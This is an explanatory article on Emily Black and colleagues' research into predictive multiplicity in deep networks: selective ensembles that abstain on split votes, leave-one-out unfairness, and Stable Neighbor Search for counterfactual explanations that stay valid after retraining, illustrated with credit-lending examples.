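# Emily Black's selective ensembles and consistent counterfactual explanations for deep networks

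## What can change for an individual when a deep network is retrained?

Training a deep network starts from random numbers, and retraining it from different ones can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but decides some individual cases differently. Selective ensembles and consistent counterfactual explanations are two techniques for addressing this in machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. The computer scientist Emily Black and several co-authors presented both at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2022.

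A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a car loan. The bank screens applications with a deep network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The bank's engineers trained it on records of past borrowers. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of the gap between the network's predictions and what the borrowers did. The random seed, a number the engineers choose freely, determines the starting weights. If the engineers train the network with two different seeds, each version might correctly predict what 82% of the borrowers in a test set not used in training did. Yet the first version rejects the applicant and the second accepts her, although her income and debts, the training data and the bank's lending policy are the same.

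Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that, like these two, are about equally accurate but treat some individuals differently. When their predictions differ, as they do here, it is called predictive multiplicity. The applicant's outcome is also arbitrary because it depends on a training choice that nobody can justify. The bank can defend using income as a criterion, but it can't defend choosing one seed over another.

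Two kinds of retraining matter here. In random-seed retraining, engineers keep the data and settings fixed but start from new initial weights. In leave-one-out retraining, they keep the initial weights and remove one training example, such as a former customer. Both are mild tests, because a bank that updates its model will usually change more than this.

Even so, they change many predictions on real data. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks from different seeds on 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. Accuracy averaged 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so by this usual measure the networks were interchangeable. The researchers then drew 24 of them at random and compared every pair. At least one pair disagreed on 8.2% of the people in the test data. With leave-one-out retraining, the share was 3.1%.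 On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, the shares were 57% and 26%. These figures count everyone on whom any two of the 24 networks disagreed, so a single retraining would change the predictions for fewer people.

### Why equal accuracy settles so little

Two networks can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. If each misclassifies 18% of applicants in a yes-or-no decision, and no applicant is misclassified by both, they disagree about 36% of applicants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) states that if the best model has error rate $R$, and a competing model's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher, the two can disagree on at most $2R + \epsilon$ of the cases. This limit is higher when the best model is less accurate.

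Marx and colleagues also built a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four combinations of features has 25 people, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four different classifiers do this, and each gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 people, and the answer for each of the 100 people depends on which of the four is used. Better testing would not help to choose among them, because they are equally accurate.

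Marx and colleagues defined two measures for a set of near-best models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if a single competitor replaced the original model. On the COMPAS data, used to predict reoffending, they found a competing model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave different predictions for over 17% of individuals. Across all such competitors, the prediction for 44% of individuals depended on the choice of model. They argued that these people should have a say in which model an institution deploys. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended both measures from yes-or-no predictions to risk scores.

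Those results on COMPAS came from linear classifiers, for which the researchers could search the competing models exactly. Deep networks are far more flexible. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare training a deep network to solving a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the equations don't determine which to choose. Similarly, many settings of the weights reach nearly the same loss, and the one that training ends at depends on factors such as the starting point.

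In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of the language model BERT whose initial training differed only in the seed, then trained each copy further in 20 separate runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. On most of the harder tests, which probe for shortcuts such as reliance on overlapping words, scores varied much more, and the standard score was a poor guide to which models would do well. D'Amour and colleagues were mainly concerned with how models behave in new settings, but the loan applicant faces the problem even on ordinary cases of the kind the network was built for.

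### Arbitrariness as a form of unfairness

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, took the single person as their unit. Most definitions of fairness compare one group with another, or one person with someone similar. Theirs compares a person's outcome with the outcome the same person would have had if one stranger had been missing from the training data. For a person $x$, a training procedure $h$ and training data $S$, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

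$$\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x)=\max_{i,k}\left|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S^{(\setminus i)}}(x)=k]\right|$$

Here $S^{(\setminus i)}$ is the training data without example $i$, $k$ runs over the possible outcomes, and the probabilities are taken over the random choices in training. The score is 0 if no single removal affects the person's chances, and 1 if some removal makes a guaranteed outcome impossible. It uses the maximum because an average over all removals could hide a few people whose chances vary very erratically with the training data.

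The formula does not measure whether predictions are correct. If the network wrongly rejects the applicant after every retraining, the rejection is unjust but not arbitrary in this sense. Black and Fredrikson also accept that arbitrary predictions may be harmless when the stakes are low. They object to arbitrariness in decisions that need a justification, such as loan decisions or arrests based on a facial-recognition match.

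Their main finding is that deep networks often fail this test, even when their accuracy is high or the gap between training and test performance is small. One experiment used the Adult data set, from the US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. The researchers removed one 39-year-old man, a service worker with an 11th-grade education. The retrained network reversed the prediction for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree, which the original network had made with a confidence of 0.87. Removing him changed 603 predictions in total, about 2% of the data set. When the researchers removed 100 different people one at a time, the prediction flipped at least once for about 10% of individuals.

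Linear models on the same data changed far fewer predictions, nearly all of them low-confidence ones, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the deep networks rather than the data. Black and Fredrikson offer a geometric explanation. A linear model draws one straight boundary between acceptance and rejection, so a small shift affects only people near it. A deep network's boundary can bend anywhere, and removing one training example can move it in regions far from that example. On most of their data sets, a substantial share of the unstable predictions had a confidence above 0.9, so a bank could not find the affected applicants just by looking for low-confidence predictions.

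### Explanations, and the advice they contain

Suppose the bank uses the first network, which rejects the applicant, and she asks why. The bank could answer with a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. Her debt might count heavily against her and her years in the same job slightly in her favour. Many attribution methods for deep networks start from the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each input changes.

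Or the bank could offer a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of her application that the network would accept: the same income and job, say, with $4,000 less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed such explanations as a way to understand decisions, to contest them and to alter future ones. Formally, if $F$ is the network, $x$ her application and $c$ the outcome she wants, the counterfactual is

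$$x_c=\operatorname*{argmin}_{x':\,F(x')=c} q(x',x)$$

where $q$ is the quantity to keep small. Usually $q$ is the distance between the two applications, so the search looks for the smallest change that secures approval. The cost of a counterfactual is this distance, $\lVert x-x_c\rVert$. Many methods add constraints, for example that the advice must not require her to change her age.

An applicant has recourse if she can change the decision by acting on the advice. Lenders and regulators also have a legal reason to care about such explanations. Black and Fredrikson wrote in 2021 that European data-protection law required creditors who automate decisions to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that US consumer-protection rules gave a right to explanation in lending.

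Retraining can undermine both kinds of answer. Attributions may change even when the decision does not. Black, Leino and Fredrikson proved that for any yes-or-no classifier there is a second one that gives every input the same label but has the gradients of an unrelated function, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. The proof shifts the unrelated function up by a constant where the first classifier says "yes" and down by a constant where it says "no", which matches the labels without changing the gradients. This shows only what is possible, but their experiments also found large differences in practice. On the German Credit dataset, two networks trained from different random seeds shared on average little more than one of their five most important features for the same person. A single network's top five features for two random people overlapped by about one. A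 second network could therefore reject the same applicant again, but with mostly different features ranked as most important.

The risk is more concrete when an applicant acts on a counterfactual. She spends a year paying off $4,000 and submits exactly the application that the bank described, but the bank has since retrained its network. The advice was correct for the old network, and the new one may reject her. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) note that discussions of counterfactuals often assume that the model that produces the advice will also judge the new application. In practice, institutions retrain models after small updates to the data, or adjust them to keep them working as intended. The applicant cannot see these changes, and she will have paid off the $4,000 even if doing so no longer earns her the loan.

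### The two papers

In *Selective ensembles for consistent predictions*, Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson study how a system can give a person the same prediction regardless of the arbitrary choices made in training. Their method trains several networks, takes a vote, and returns no prediction when the vote is too evenly split. Black and Zifan Wang, who contributed equally, wrote the paper on counterfactuals with Fredrikson and Anupam Datta. They study how to find advice that still holds after retraining. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, moves a counterfactual to a nearby point where the outcome is more likely to survive retraining. All five researchers were then at Carnegie Mellon University. Black's web page for the selective ensembles paper now lists her as a professor of computer science with interests in AI fairness and policy.

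Both studies use the German and Taiwanese credit data, brain recordings for detecting seizures, and patient records for choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Each adds a few more public benchmarks. For tabular data, both use small feed-forward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output. The one for Taiwanese credit, for example, has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Only the ensembles paper includes image networks, one for pictures of clothing and a larger one for tissue samples from colorectal cancer.

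Both papers test random-seed and leave-one-out retraining separately. In the counterfactuals paper, Black, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta train one base network per data set, generate the advice from it, and then train 100 more networks for each kind of retraining to see whether the advice still works. They also make the graphics processor run deterministically to remove other sources of chance. This control means that the experiments leave out larger changes, such as a new architecture or a batch of new customers. The researchers acknowledge this limit for their own paper and leave those changes to future work.

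## How does a selective ensemble decide when to abstain, and what did it achieve?

An ordinary ensemble trains several networks and returns the label that most of them choose. Voting averages out much of the randomness of a single training run, but a close vote can still reverse when the bank trains a new set of networks. If six of ten networks accept the loan applicant, perhaps only four of the next ten will. A selective ensemble returns the leading label only when chance is unlikely to explain its lead. Otherwise it abstains, and the bank must decide the case another way.

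The vote is meant to find the mode prediction, the label that a training procedure gives most often to an input over all its random choices. If 70% of possible seeds produce a network that accepts the applicant, her mode prediction is acceptance. Black and colleagues write it as

$$g(x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{y}\;\Pr_{S}\left[P(S;x)=y\right]$$

where $P$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the random choice, and $P(S;x)$ is the label that the resulting network gives to $x$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so the ensemble estimates it from a sample, much as a poll estimates an election result.

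The mode prediction does not depend on any particular seed, so a system that always returned it would treat the applicant the same way after every retraining, though not necessarily correctly. A selective ensemble is designed to avoid predictions that another training run could reverse, whereas most abstention methods are designed to avoid wrong predictions.

### The vote and the test

The procedure has four steps:

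1. Train $n$ networks, each with its own independent random choice, such as a new seed.
2. Give each of these constituent models one vote on the input.
3. Take the two labels with the most votes, $n_A$ and $n_B$, and run a two-sided binomial test. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if both labels were equally likely.
4. Return the leading label if the p-value is at most a chosen threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise, abstain.

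With $m=n_A+n_B$ votes for the top two labels and $n_A>n_B$, the p-value is

$$p=2\sum_{k=n_A}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

The main experiments use $\alpha=0.05$. At that threshold, an ensemble of five models can never answer a yes-or-no question, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 0.0625. An ensemble of ten answers on a 9–1 vote (p = 0.021) but abstains on an 8–2 vote (p = 0.109). Fifteen models need at least 12 votes for one label, and twenty need 15. The required majority falls from 90% to 80% and then 75%, so a bank that trains more networks gets more answers. With 1,000 networks, the required majority would be about 53%.

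A two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up is valid even when there are more than two labels, although the ensemble chooses which two to compare only after counting the votes, and the leader of a noisy count has often been lucky. Hung and Fithian (2016) proved this in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214, with the rest spread over eleven other options. If Trump and Cruz had equal support, the chance of a split this uneven in their combined 490 votes would be 0.006. That is enough to conclude that Trump led the whole field, without correcting for the number of candidates. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) disputes their handling of ties for first place, but its example is a three-way tie, which cannot arise in a yes-or-no vote.

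Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had already used this result to build a classifier that abstains. They wanted to protect image classifiers from tiny changes designed to fool them, so they added random noise to many copies of an image, classified each copy with the same network, and counted the predictions as votes. Black and colleagues kept the test and the abstention rule but replaced the noisy copies of the input with retrained copies of the network.

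### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 in the paper limits how often a selective ensemble contradicts the mode prediction. If $\hat g_n$ is an ensemble of $n$ models, then for every input $x$

$$\Pr\left[\hat g_n(x)\text{ is an answer and }\hat g_n(x)\neq g(x)\right]\le\alpha$$

This probability is taken over the random choices that produce the ensemble. For yes-or-no decisions, the risk is smaller than $\alpha$. It is greatest for a person on whom the possible networks split almost evenly, and even then the less common label gets at least nine of ten votes only about 1.1% of the time.

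The theorem counts abstentions as harmless, so it doesn't limit the share of an ensemble's answers that contradict the mode prediction. Suppose 51% of possible networks would accept the applicant. By the binomial formula, a ten-model ensemble would answer in only about 2% of cases, but about 42% of those answers would be rejections. The bank therefore can't treat every answer as 95% certain to match the mode prediction.

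A second result limits how often two separately trained ensembles, such as the bank's old system and its replacement, can differ. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on the average abstention rate. On average, an ensemble contradicts the mode prediction or abstains on at most a share $\alpha+\beta$ of inputs. Two ensembles can differ only where at least one of them does this, so on average they differ on at most a share $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of inputs. This bound includes cases where one ensemble answers and the other abstains.

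Both results assume that the ensemble's models are drawn independently from one declared source of randomness. If engineers vary only the random seed, the guarantee covers a new ensemble trained with other seeds on the same data, but not one trained on next year's customer data or with a different architecture, because either change can alter the mode prediction.

### The experiments

Black and colleagues tested the method on five tabular data sets and two image sets. For each kind of retraining, they trained 500 networks per tabular set and 200 per image set. They drew 24 ensembles of a given size from each tabular pool of networks and compared all 276 pairs. They drew ten ensembles from each image pool and reported 40 comparisons, although ten ensembles make 45 pairs. They repeated the draws ten times and averaged the results.

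The table gives their results for random-seed retraining. The two "disagreement" columns show the share of test inputs on which at least one pair gave different labels. In the last column, every abstention counts as an error.

| Data set | Disagreement, single networks | Disagreement, ordinary ensembles of 20 | Abstention rate, selective ensembles of 20 | Accuracy, ordinary ensembles of 20 | Accuracy, selective ensembles of 20 |
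|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Clothing images | 6.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Tissue images | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 92.8% | 92.1% |

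For single networks on the two image sets, an appendix to the paper gives higher figures, 11.3% and 6.6%, without explaining the difference.

Ordinary voting removes most of the disagreement. Twenty-model ensembles still disagreed on 15.5% of the test data on German Credit, and on between 1% and 3% on the other data sets. No two selective ensembles gave the same input different labels on any of the seven data sets, with either kind of retraining. Selective ensembles of twenty models abstained on 16.5% of German Credit and between 1.4% and 3.6% of the other data sets. With ten models, the German Credit rate was 29.1%. Leave-one-out retraining changes the models less, and with it twenty-model ensembles abstained on 7.9% of German Credit and at most 2.3% of the other data sets.

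On the tabular data sets, the share of people on whom the selective ensembles abstained was nearly the same as the share on whom the ordinary ensembles disagreed. Although the abstention rate is an average for a single ensemble and the disagreement rate counts conflicts among 24, their similarity suggests that the method mostly replaces conflicting answers with abstentions and changes little for everyone else.

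On German Credit, selective ensembles abstained on 16.5% of people, and their accuracy was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of ordinary ensembles. The ordinary ensembles must therefore have been right about roughly half of the people on whom the selective ensembles abstained, so the predictions given up were no better than a coin toss in a yes-or-no decision. The same calculation gives about half for Adult and Taiwanese credit. When the selective ensembles did give an answer on German Credit, they were right about 80% of the time.

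A stricter threshold makes a selective ensemble abstain more often. At $\alpha=0.01$, a ten-model ensemble has to be unanimous to make a prediction, and its abstention rate on German Credit rose from 29.1% to 44.9%.

### Contradictory answers and inconsistent abstention

The zero disagreement rate in these results covers only pairs of ensembles that both answer. Five-model ensembles also had zero disagreement, but they abstained on every input at $\alpha=0.05$, so their accuracy was zero too. For yes-or-no decisions, the voting rule itself makes contradictions rare. Even if half the possible networks said yes for a person and half said no, only about 2 in 10,000 pairs of ten-model ensembles would give opposite answers.

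But the applicant faces three possible outcomes: acceptance, rejection and no answer. Retraining can still move her between an answer and no answer. Suppose that each network accepts her with probability 0.8, independently of the others. This is a calculation from the binomial formula and not one of the paper's experiments. A ten-model ensemble answers if at least nine networks agree, and the probability of that is

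$$10(0.8)^9(0.2)+(0.8)^{10}\approx 0.38$$

Nearly all of these answers are acceptances. The probability that one ensemble answers and another abstains is $2\times0.376\times0.624$, or about 47%, while the probability that they give opposite answers is about three in a million. The applicant would go from an acceptance to no answer, or the reverse, in almost half of all retrainings, but the reported measure would show perfect consistency. Two ordinary ten-model ensembles that broke ties at random would disagree about her only about 4% of the time.

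Larger ensembles reduce the problem slowly. With twenty models, an ensemble would answer about 80% of the time, and two such ensembles would still disagree about 31% of the time on whether to answer.

Few people in the data are likely to be such borderline cases, and the abstention rates limit how many there can be. Because no two ensembles contradicted each other, an average pair can differ on at most twice the average abstention rate. For twenty-model ensembles, that limit is 33% of people on German Credit but less than 5% on Taiwanese credit. Black and colleagues do not report the actual figures. Their theoretical bound counts these differences but is too loose to help much. On Taiwanese credit, $2(\alpha+\beta)$ is 14.6%, more than the 8.2% of people on whom any two of 24 single networks disagreed.

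An abstention's effect on the applicant depends on what the bank does next. Black and colleagues accept that receiving no outcome may sometimes be worse for a person than receiving an inconsistent one, and they expect a human or another procedure to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains.

Some groups would depend on that second procedure more than others. On German Credit, with ten models and new seeds, the ensembles abstained on 33.4% of younger people and 25.4% of older people. On Adult, the rates were 5.3% for men and 2.3% for women. Counting abstentions as errors, Black and colleagues found that selective ensembles usually changed accuracy gaps between groups by no more than one percentage point. The exception was German Credit, where single networks were 10 points less accurate for younger people than for older people, and twenty-model selective ensembles widened the gap to almost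 15 points. But the direction of the difference in abstention rates is not stable on such a small data set. With leave-one-out retraining and twenty models, the ensembles abstained slightly more often on older people, at 8.4% against 7.1%.

### Do ensembles also steady the explanations?

Two networks that both reject the applicant can still give different reasons, since matching labels do not guarantee matching gradients. To prove this in Theorem 3.1, Black and colleagues take a yes-or-no classifier $H$, with labels $1$ and $-1$, and an unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and differentiable piece by piece. They build a second classifier whose label is the sign of

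$$\hat h(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)-\inf g+c & \text{if } H(x)=1\\ g(x)-\sup g-c & \text{if } H(x)=-1\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. If $g$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, for example, the construction adds $1+c$ wherever $H$ accepts and subtracts $1+c$ wherever it rejects.

At the decision boundary, $\hat h$ would still jump from positive to negative. Within a distance $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary, the construction therefore multiplies $\hat h$ by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so that the function goes smoothly to zero there.

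To see how much attributions differ between real networks, Black and colleagues used saliency maps, which score each feature by the gradient of the prediction, and compared the five top-ranked features. On German Credit, two networks shared little more than one of the five for the same person. The overlap was even lower on the seizure recordings, where two networks shared only 12% of these features for the same recording, less than the 14% that a single network shared across different recordings. Two networks agreed more on Taiwanese credit, where they shared 76% for the same person, and on Adult, where they shared 83%. A single network shared 55% and 46% across different people on those two data sets. For one German Credit applicant they plotted, some features counted in favour of a prediction in one network and against the same prediction in another.

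Averaging helps. For an ensemble, Black and colleagues took the mean of the networks' gradients toward the label with the most votes. If each network's gradient equals a common average plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean over $n$ networks has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the average gradients of two features. The probability that an ensemble ranks them in the right order is then

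$$\Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the gap is half of $\sigma$, a single network gets the order right about 64% of the time and twenty networks about 94%. Black and colleagues offer this as an intuition that depends on simplified noise, but their measurements agree with it. Attributions became more similar as ensembles grew, and on average ensembling doubled the agreement on the main measures.

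This gain comes from averaging, so ordinary ensembles have it too. Selective ensembles did markedly better than ordinary ones only where they abstained often, as on German Credit, and part of that improvement comes from leaving people with unstable predictions out of the comparison. Theorem 4.1 covers only labels, and the paper proves no similar limit on how far two ensembles' attributions can differ.

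## Why do counterfactual explanations fail after retraining, and how does Stable Neighbor Search help?

An applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation will probably face a newer network than the one that produced the advice. In their paper on counterfactuals, Black and colleagues measure the risk to her with the invalidation rate, the share of retrained models that no longer give a counterfactual its promised outcome:

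$$\mathrm{IV}(x_c,\Theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\Theta}\,\mathbb{I}\left[F(x_c;\theta')\neq F(x_c;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the base network, which produced the counterfactual $x_c$, and $\Theta$ is the distribution of weights that retraining can produce. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the base and retrained networks classify $x_c$ differently and 0 otherwise. If the bank trains 100 new networks and 56 of them reject the application the bank described, the invalidation rate is 56%.

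The usual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the network's decision, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the outcome again. If the applicant repays $4,000 because that is the least that would earn her the loan, a retrained network with a threshold of $4,100 will reject her.

### The case for costlier advice

One remedy is to recommend more than the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) gave a theoretical argument for this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They split the total distance from the applicant to the counterfactual into the part before the decision boundary and the part beyond it. They assumed that the first part is the same on average for the counterfactuals they compare, and that a new model shifts the boundary by a random amount that averages zero. A counterfactual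 at a greater total distance then lies farther beyond the boundary on average, so the boundary is less likely to shift past it. They concluded that methods that minimise total distance favour the counterfactuals most likely to fail.

The argument works well for a linear model. Suppose a bank looks at a single feature $u$ and accepts everyone above 1. It could advise an applicant at 0.8 to reach 1.1, 1.5 or 1.9. If retraining raises the threshold to 1.2, only the smallest change, to 1.1, fails.

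Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, gave experimental support for advice that involves larger changes. They compared methods that seek the smallest change with one that keeps the counterfactual close to realistic data. One rejected applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late and four more than 90 days late. The advice from a smallest-change method was to have two payments 30 to 59 days late instead of three, and two 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The advice from the method based on realistic data was to have no late payments at all. This is a bigger change, but it makes the applicant resemble the people the model correctly accepts.

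The researchers generated advice from one linear model or random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and checked it on others of similar accuracy. The realistic advice still worked more often in almost every comparison. They also proved that, with a perfect model of the data, it requires at most twice as much change as the advice requiring the least change, though they expected a larger gap in practice. They left open whether lasting advice could also require the least change.

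### Why cost is a poor guide in deep networks

The argument for costlier advice assumes that moving farther from the applicant also means moving farther from any boundary. A deep network can have several boundaries. Suppose it accepts only values of $u$ between 1 and 2, and retraining moves these limits to 1.2 and 1.8. For the applicant at 0.8, the three possible pieces of advice now turn out differently:

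| Counterfactual | Cost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.3 | Rejected |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | Accepted |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | Rejected |

The costliest advice fails because it ends up close to the second boundary.

Black and colleagues prove a version of this in Theorem 1, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is

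$$F(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left\{w_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x)\right\}$$

Take a point $x$ and two decision boundaries, $H_1$ and $H_2$, such that the nearest points to $x$ on their extended planes belong to the boundaries themselves. Then there is another point $x'$ with

$$d(x',H_1)\ge d(x,H_1)\quad\text{and}\quad d(x',H_2)=0$$

where $d$ is the distance to a boundary. In other words, it is possible to move away from one boundary and land exactly on another. The proof takes a small step away from $H_1$ and then moves straight to $H_2$. It assumes that the boundaries are at right angles, so the second move doesn't bring the point closer to $H_1$. At other angles the first step may have to be longer, and the required length grows without limit as the boundaries become parallel.

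By Lemma 1, if no such point exists, the two boundaries are the same. Black and colleagues conclude that cost is always a good guide to the distance from a boundary only in linear models.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens to real applicants, so Black and colleagues tested how well cost predicts invalidation on six data sets. They fitted a straight line to the costs and invalidation rates of counterfactuals from five methods. The fit's $R^2$, the share of the variation in invalidation that cost accounts for, was 0.17 on one data set and at most 0.06 on the others. On Taiwanese credit, counterfactuals from one method had an average cost of 2.65 and failed on 72% of networks trained from new seeds, while those from another had an average cost of 0.75 and failed on 24%.

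Cost still matters somewhat. A straight-line fit can miss a curved relationship between cost and stability, and Black and colleagues found that stable counterfactuals usually cost more than the minimum. But among counterfactuals above that minimum, cost alone does not identify which ones will survive retraining.

### What the gradients reveal about stability

Black and colleagues looked for a better signal in the network's gradients. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Within a region, the gradient is perpendicular to a nearby piece of the boundary or to an extension of one. If the gradients around a point barely change when the network changes, the nearby boundaries have probably not moved much.

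Theorem 2 limits how much these gradients can change when engineers retrain only the top layer of a network and freeze the rest. This is a simple form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network. Write the network's raw score as $f(x)=w^{\top}h(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the frozen layers and $w$ contains the top layer's weights. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\chi(x;w)$ be the average gradient of this confidence over a chosen set of points around $x$. For any new top-layer weights $w'$ within a distance $\Delta$ of the old ones,

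$$\lVert\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\rVert\le K\left[s\,\lVert w-\lambda w'\rVert+C\right],\qquad C=\tfrac12\left(\lVert w\rVert+\tfrac12\Delta\right)$$

$K$ is the local Lipschitz constant of $h$, which limits how fast its output can change around $x$. $s$ is the slope of the sigmoid at $x$, and $\lambda$ is the slope under the new weights divided by the slope under the old ones. The slope is 0.25 when the network's confidence is 0.5 and about 0.05 when it is 0.95. The bound therefore favours counterfactuals with high confidence and a small local Lipschitz constant.

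$K$ can affect the bound more than confidence can. $K$ multiplies the whole bracket, so halving it halves the bound. The term that depends on confidence is never larger than $C$, so even perfect confidence can at most halve the bound. The bound is also loose, because the right-hand side is still $K\lVert w\rVert/2$ when the weights, and therefore the gradients, do not change.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2 does not directly bound invalidation and covers only changes to the last layer. In the preprint's list of contributions, they described it as a result about small changes in training. In the published version, they limited that description to changes in the last layer, though they say the result suggests stability under other small changes. The theorem gives them a reason to try a particular kind of search, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting advice will remain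 valid after retraining.

### From the theorem to a search

Stable Neighbor Search (SNS) takes a counterfactual $x$ that another method has found and looks within a fixed radius $\delta$ for a more stable one. Black and colleagues derive what it maximises in five steps:

1. Start with the ideal goal. Among nearby points $x'$ with the desired outcome, maximise the confidence $\sigma(x')$ minus the local Lipschitz constant. They use the constant for the whole network here, because full retraining can change any layer.
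2. Replace the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient norm on the straight line from the zero vector to $x'$. The points on this line are $tx'$, with $t$ between 0 and 1.
3. Avoid second derivatives. Reducing a gradient norm by gradient descent requires the gradient of a gradient, which is expensive to compute. The researchers instead use the slope of the score along the line, $\partial\sigma(tx')/\partial t$. Divided by the length of $x'$, this slope is a lower bound on the gradient norm.
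4. Replace the largest slope with the area under the score curve, on the idea that a flatter curve will have more area under it.
5. Drop the separate confidence term, because increasing the area also tends to increase the confidence.

The result is

$$x_c=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\delta}\int_0^1\sigma(tx')\,dt$$

In practice, the researchers approximate the integral with ten points along the line and run the search for 200 steps.

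The link between a Lipschitz constant and the largest gradient norm is a standard result, but much of the rest is heuristic. The researchers choose to check only one line in step 2. In step 3, a small lower bound does not guarantee a small gradient, because the score can still change steeply in directions across the line. The researchers also drop the division by length as if length were constant, although it differs between candidate points. Nothing proves that the larger area in step 4 comes with a smaller maximum slope.

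A case with one feature shows how these steps interact. Let the score be $\sigma(4(u-1))$, which passes 0.5 at $u=1$. The integral is then

$$\int_0^1\sigma(4(tu-1))\,dt=\frac{\ln(1+e^{4(u-1)})-\ln(1+e^{-4})}{4u}$$

It is about 0.26 at $u=1.25$ and 0.50 at $u=2$. Starting from $u=1.25$, SNS would therefore choose $u=2$ over its starting point if the radius were at least 0.75, and the confidence would rise from 0.73 to 0.98. The goal in step 2 also favours $u=2$, because the largest gradient is 1 on both lines and only the confidence differs. But the goal in step 3 omits the division by length, so the slopes are 1.25 and 2, and it would favour the less confident point, $u=1.25$. The area in step 4 happens to favour $u=2$ again.

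The area can also lead the search to the wrong point. If the network in the earlier example, which accepts only values between 1 and 2, has a score of almost 1 in that range and almost 0 elsewhere, the integral is roughly the share of the line that lies in the accepted range: 9% for the counterfactual at 1.1, 33% at 1.5 and 47% at 1.9. With a large enough radius, SNS would choose 1.9 over 1.5, although only 1.5 survives the retraining in that example. This case is constructed and isn't one of the paper's experiments, but it means the evidence for SNS has to come from real data.

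The meaning of the zero vector also depends on how the data is scaled. The researchers scaled every feature in German Credit to an average of zero, so there the zero vector represents an average applicant. They scaled the features in Taiwanese credit to run from 0 to 1, so there it represents someone with the lowest value on every feature. A different scaling would change the line, and possibly the advice, even if the network made the same decisions.

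### How well the advice survived

Black and colleagues tested SNS on six tabular data sets, with 100 retrained networks for each kind of retraining. The data sets were German Credit, Taiwanese credit, the seizure recordings, the warfarin records, HELOC (10,459 applications for home-equity credit) and CTG (2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate).

They compared SNS with five other methods. Two of these follow Wachter and colleagues and minimise the distance from the original input, measured either as the sum of the changes to all features ($\ell_1$) or as the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$). A third, projected gradient descent, searches within a growing radius until it finds a counterfactual. The last two look for realistic counterfactuals. One is by Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise, and the other, based on the work of Pawelczyk and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns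 a compressed representation of the data. SNS started from the counterfactuals found by the first three methods.

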